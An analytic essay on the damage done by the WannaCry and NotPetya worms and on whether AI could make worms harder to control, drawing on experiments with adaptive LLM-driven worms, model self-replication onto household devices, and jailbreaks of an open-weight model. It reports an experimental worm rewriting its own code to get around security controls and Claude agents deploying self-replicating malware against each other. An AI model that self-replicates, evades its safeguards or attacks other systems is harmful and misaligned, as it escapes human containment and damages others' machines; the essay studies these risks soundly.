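The actual cost may be a poor guide to what such a worm could do, because a researcher activated WannaCry's kill switch after about seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimated what would have happened otherwise by assuming that infections kept doubling every 1.2 hours. The number of infected machines after *t* more hours would then be

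230,000 × 2^(*t*/1.2).

After four more hours, this gives about 2.3 million machines. If WannaCry really cost $2 billion, or about $8,700 per machine, the damage would by then have reached $20 billion. It would have been about $200 billion after eight hours and about $2 trillion after twelve. After thirteen, the worm would have run out of vulnerable computers, even if nobody had installed the patch.

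Halstead and Righetti do not believe the larger numbers, and give several reasons why the calculation fails as a forecast. One is that growth levels off. WannaCry chose addresses at random, so once it had infected half the vulnerable machines, half the vulnerable machines it reached would already have been infected. This matters only late in an outbreak. At 2.3 million machines, WannaCry would have reached under 1% of the 400 million computers that were vulnerable before the patch. Many owners had already installed the patch, so the real pool was smaller, but probably still too large for saturation to matter at that point.

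Defenders would have reacted sooner than that, disconnecting their companies' networks and installing the patch as the news spread. An attacker could get around this by programming the payload to wait until the worm had infected many machines, but such a worm would be harder to write. Halstead and Righetti think defenders' reactions make damage above $200 billion less plausible.

They also doubt that cost rises in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less to the cost. Cleaning up 100 million machines is also cheaper per machine than cleaning up one million, because people can reuse the same methods. They think this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible.

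Judging by the companies' own figures, a constant cost per machine also seems a poor assumption. Maersk lost about $6,000 for each PC and server it rebuilt. Merck had just over 40,000 infected machines, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division. Its loss per machine was therefore about $17,000 using the figure it reported for 2017, or $35,000 using the figure in its insurance claim.

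However, the cost per machine could rise if a worm stopped most shipping companies at once, because almost no customers could switch to another. When NotPetya stopped Maersk, some customers could switch, and Crosignani and colleagues found that customers without alternatives lost the most.

### Worst cases, then and now

The most detailed worst-case estimates come from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which published three scenarios in 2019 for a fictional ransomware worm called Bashe. The worm arrives in an email. When an employee opens it, the worm spreads through the company's network and mails itself to everyone in the infected machines' address books. Halstead and Righetti summarise the results, but the numbers of computers they give for the second and third scenarios are their own inferences.

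| Scenario | Share of the world's devices with a targeted operating system | Computers encrypted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 43% | 30 million | $85 billion |
| S2 | 97% | about 60 million | $159 billion |
| X1 (also deletes backups) | 97% | about 73 million | $193 billion |

The total in each scenario is less than $3,000 per computer, much less than Halstead and Righetti's figure for NotPetya. They take this as some evidence that their estimate of the cost per infection is too high for a very large outbreak.

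The scenarios could also be too mild. Lloyd's assumed that the worm would infect about 15% of the computers at a typical affected company, whereas NotPetya infected 90% at one Ukrainian bank. An exploit like EternalBlue would spread the worm more easily than an email that someone has to open. And Lloyd's put indirect losses at less than half of direct losses, while Crosignani and colleagues found that customers lost four times as much as the companies NotPetya hit. The two studies define direct and indirect losses differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. If the ratio from NotPetya held for the mildest Bashe scenario, total losses would be close to $300 billion.

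Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. This is a judgment that draws on several poor models. Besides the doubling calculation and the Lloyd's scenarios, they considered what would have happened if NotPetya had hit the whole world as hard as Ukraine. If it had cost 0.5% of world GDP, the damage would have been $408 billion. One official said that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the computers in Ukraine. The same share of the world's roughly two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion, without counting any lost business. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which does not follow from their own inputs.)

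They think a worm would have a harder time today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users that WannaCry had infected, and that Windows 10 had prevented or mitigated NotPetya. Security software used to look mainly for the code of known malware, but now also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer suddenly trying to contact many others. That could work even against an exploit nobody has seen before. Attackers would probably need to chain three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone.

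These are good reasons to expect fewer successful worms, but they are less useful for judging how much damage a successful one would do. The claims about Windows 10 come from Microsoft, which sells it, and both 2017 worms used exploits that a patch already covered. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that today's defences are difficult to judge without knowing what the best attackers can do, which is mostly classified. They use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion for the cost of a major data-damaging worm today.

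### What the figures can support

NotPetya probably cost between $3 billion and $20 billion, and Bossert's $10 billion is a reasonable single figure if read as a rough estimate. Eight companies alone reported $1.8 billion in damage, which is enough to show that a worm's damage isn't limited to millions of dollars. The evidence is too weak to tell whether NotPetya cost five or fifteen times as much as WannaCry.

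Cost estimates for older worms are too unreliable to add much. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the cost of the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the published figures for worms before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

That leaves two events for judging how often such damage occurs. Halstead and Righetti spread their cost over 2009 to 2025 and put the average damage at around $1 billion a year. NotPetya accounts for about nine tenths of that average. Even if the two outbreaks were independent, two events in 17 years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 70 years to about two every five years. But they were not independent, because both worms used the same stolen exploit within seven weeks of each other. The 2017 outbreaks are therefore closer to one event than two for estimating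 how often attackers get the means to build such a worm.

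## Would AI make the spread of malware harder to control?

The worms described so far all spread out of control without AI. The Morris worm overloaded computers because its limit on copies was badly designed, and NotPetya crossed borders through the networks of multinational companies. In each case, the code copied itself and many machines shared a weakness. Using AI to make SQL Slammer or NotPetya faster would hardly have changed the outcome, because both already spread faster than defenders could respond.

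The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 is a recent test of this argument. It spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of the developers' packages. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 compromised packages. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks thought, with moderate confidence, that the author had used an AI model to write some of the code, but the worm did not use AI to spread.

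Shai-Hulud therefore supports the claim that worms don't need AI. It fits less well with the idea that software flaws are the root of the problem, because it relied on stolen credentials and on developers' trust in one another's packages. The Morris worm and NotPetya also relied partly on passwords and trust.

But this shows only that worms can escape without AI. AI could still raise the risk in two ways, which people often confuse. It could help more people build ordinary worms like WannaCry, which would mean more outbreaks of a familiar kind. A worm could also use an AI model itself to choose or write its attack for each computer it reaches. The methods that ended earlier outbreaks might not work against these adaptive worms.

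### More people able to build ordinary worms

The most detailed estimate of the first effect comes from a small survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. The first wave had 13 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 8 cybersecurity experts, and the second had 13 superforecasters and 4 experts. Respondents compared a scenario in which AI stopped improving with one in which it let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. By default, the AI models had no safeguards and were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them and the developer could not switch them off.

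Halstead and Righetti's risk model combines attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage a worm would do. In the second scenario, expected damage from the first major data-damaging worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher. When respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

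The direct estimates look high against the historical record. If damage rose at most fivefold and reached $20 billion or more, respondents must have expected at least $4 billion a year even without further progress in AI, which is about four times the average since 2009. They may have thought that the models of 2025 had already raised the risk, or given weight to worst cases that have not happened yet. The ratios are probably more informative than the totals, but with only four experts in the second wave, one different answer could have moved the experts' median a lot. The survey also excluded worms that rewrite themselves, so its estimates do not apply to adaptive worms.

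The scenario has become much less hypothetical since the survey, when frontier models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits on its own. The median expert had expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both forecasts now appear conservative, but they did not think AI had reached the threshold, because Mythos was not publicly available without strong safeguards.

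By September a public model had a similar ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build working exploits from start to finish. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the security firm Irregular also found the model unusually capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Neither test shows that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use it to build an elite exploit.

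Events have also roughly followed one policy in the survey, which would give vetted defenders a four-month head start before an open release. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws, and about five months later the company was warning about GLM-5.3. The median respondents thought such a head start would reduce the risk, but several of those surveyed doubted four months would be enough.

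Exploits may matter less than the survey's scenario implies. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models, concludes that AI adds more risk across the whole attack than in exploit-writing. This fits NotPetya, which needed a hijacked update and stolen passwords as well as exploits. If AI makes the rest of the work easier too, it loosens both constraints that seem to have kept lone hackers from using EternalBlue. Less skilled hackers would probably also make more mistakes, which played a large part in the Morris worm and perhaps in WannaCry.

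### Worms that choose their own attacks

The main evidence on adaptive worms is an experiment from June 2026, reported by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released an adaptive worm into an isolated virtual network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025, small enough for a single data-centre chip. The researchers gave it no information about the network in advance and did not intervene. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

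On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and left a running copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. It copied itself for up to seven generations. Single attempts to break in succeeded only 44% of the time. When one failed, it was usually because the model had written faulty code, but other copies could try the same machine again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three tries would succeed 82% of the time. After a week the worm controlled only 70% of the machines, so some must have been much harder to break into than others.

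Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts by drawing on public information while it ran. For two of the flaws, this included instructions for exploiting them. The worm could therefore use newly published methods, which is easier than discovering unknown flaws. This is still worrying because users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry struck, and a worm like this might leave them only a few days.

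The worm spread much more slowly than WannaCry. It grew from one copy to about 20 in a week, which is a little over four doublings, or one every 39 hours on average. WannaCry doubled every 1.2 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the test network was so small that the worm began to run out of targets, whereas WannaCry could search the whole internet. The test machines also had many different weaknesses, and WannaCry could have infected only those with the one flaw it was written to exploit. It would probably have done so very quickly, and would then have stopped.

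The timings may also overstate the adaptive worm's speed. In the main runs, all its copies used a shared pool of processors that the researchers supplied, so it never had to run its model on captured machines. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, and it worked in 69% of 32 attempts. They showed that the parts of a self-sustaining worm work, but did not run an outbreak in which the worm supplied all its own computing power.

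A more general objection is that such tests are too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, raised this objection to earlier tests in which the safety group Palisade Research studied whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him comparing such test environments to "soft jelly" and saying the results might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring.

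His objection also applies to the June worm. No machine in that network ran antivirus or monitoring software, and every machine had a weakness. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or avoid detection. However, they deliberately left out features that would help it hide, so a malicious version would be harder to catch than theirs. Models are also improving quickly. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that the success rate of Anthropic's frontier models in Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months.

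### Worms on household devices

The June worm needed a data-centre chip somewhere to run its model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an October report for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a worm could do without one by running on cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. They warn that small models may be months away from doing this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), describe three of the tests behind the warning.

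| Test | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes | It worked, very slowly | The researchers set it up themselves |
| Having a 9-billion-parameter model install another AI model on unfamiliar hardware | It succeeded on 8 of 9 types | Finding and breaking into the devices |
| Having GLM-5.2 spread across eight simulated devices | It reached all eight in four of five trials | The targets required no password or login |

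Small models could handle individual steps, but none completed the whole process. GLM-5.2 is a large model, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The model it installed on each device had only 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻, so those copies presumably could not have continued the spread on their own. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on a simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

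Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the targets were open to anyone. The use of open targets leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because a real worm has to break into its targets. The instruction to spread matters less for malware, since anyone releasing a worm would give the same instruction.

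Limited computing power would severely constrain such a worm. The 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes. Kimwolf, a real botnet made up mostly of TV boxes and cheap routers, infected more than 2 million devices at its peak. 华尔街见闻 also reports the researchers' calculation that the whole botnet would have had about as much capacity for running AI models as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

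Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a doubling time of days. If a worm doubled every three days, it would take about 60 days to grow from one device to a million, whereas WannaCry at its early rate would have taken one day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a much more alarming forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes him in its headline as saying that a swarm could be capable of this in 6 to 12 months. Neither the June nor the October experiments come close to showing that a swarm could do this, though he may have had far more capable models in mind.

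### Speed, reach and recall

On current evidence, AI does not make worms spread too fast. An adaptive worm has to work out how to attack each machine, which takes longer than using a fixed exploit. Its speed might still surprise its maker, because it would depend on which weaknesses the worm found. Results in the June experiment were fairly consistent (20.4 machines, give or take 3.2), but every run used the same kind of network.

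The case that AI would make worms spread too widely is stronger. A fixed set of exploits limits where a worm can go, whether or not its maker intended a limit. WannaCry could not infect a patched machine, so defenders could stop it by patching one machine after another. An adaptive worm can try another method, so one patch may no longer be enough. NotPetya could already use stolen passwords where its exploits failed, but its makers had to choose both methods in advance.

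If a worm depends on a commercial AI service, the provider can cut it off. A worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines avoids this, but NotPetya had no provider to cut it off either. In this respect, an adaptive worm with its own model is no harder to stop once released than the worms of 2017, and its need for powerful processors gives defenders something to look for.

A newer problem is that the worm might alter its own limits. Guan and colleagues did not tell their worm to change its code, but it did so several times, either after failed attempts or to get around local security controls. They concluded that they could not trust any safeguard the worm could reach, and contained it with controls outside the virtual machines. Someone who releases a worm on the internet has no such outside controls. A kill switch or a list of forbidden targets would have to travel with the worm,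 which could in principle remove it. By contrast, Conficker lost its keyboard check only because its makers removed it.

AI agents might also produce a worm that nobody set out to make. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to translate a shared program into another programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. This happened in a test, but it is a route to uncontrolled spread that the earlier cases lack, because a person decided to write each of those worms.

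Defenders can use AI too. Software makers can fix the 10,000 flaws that Mythos Preview helped to find before attackers discover them. But many owners were slow to patch before the earlier outbreaks, and each published fix could also help an adaptive worm target machines that still lack it. AI would help defenders most if it sped up installing patches as well as finding flaws. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may also need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. The history of worms is a reason for caution, since some of the harmless programs at Xerox PARC escaped during tests.

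### Could an adaptive worm aim better than NotPetya?

The same ability to examine each machine might let a worm avoid harming machines that aren't its targets. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued in 2017 that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, and that a maker who knows enough about the target can confine the harm to that target. Their best-known example is Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It infected many computers elsewhere, but its payload acted only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

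According to Maschmeyer, NotPetya's makers had too little time to map their victims' networks, but an adaptive worm could do some of that mapping as it spread. On Maersk's computer in Odessa, it might have inferred from the language of the files and the names of the servers that it was about to enter a Danish company's global network, and stopped there. If so, AI would weaken the trade-off Maschmeyer describes, because the attacker could gain control without spending months on each target.

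This may well not work reliably. The model in the June experiment sometimes reported weaknesses that did not exist, and a model could misidentify a machine's owner in the same way. Even a worm that chose correctly 99% of the time would damage 10,000 machines outside its target if it reached a million of them. Correct choices also would not prevent indirect harm. The truck drivers stuck outside Maersk's terminal in New Jersey had no infected computers, and a worm that inspects one machine at a time cannot easily determine who depends on that machine.

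Better targeting would also matter only to attackers who want it. NotPetya's makers left out even a crude check on language or location, which would have taken little effort, so a lack of information about their targets can't fully explain its indiscriminate spread. A state that fears retaliation or harm to its own companies might use AI to be more careful, but a vandal has no reason to. No experiment has yet tested whether an adaptive worm can limit its own spread, and Guan and colleagues designed theirs to take over as many machines as possible.
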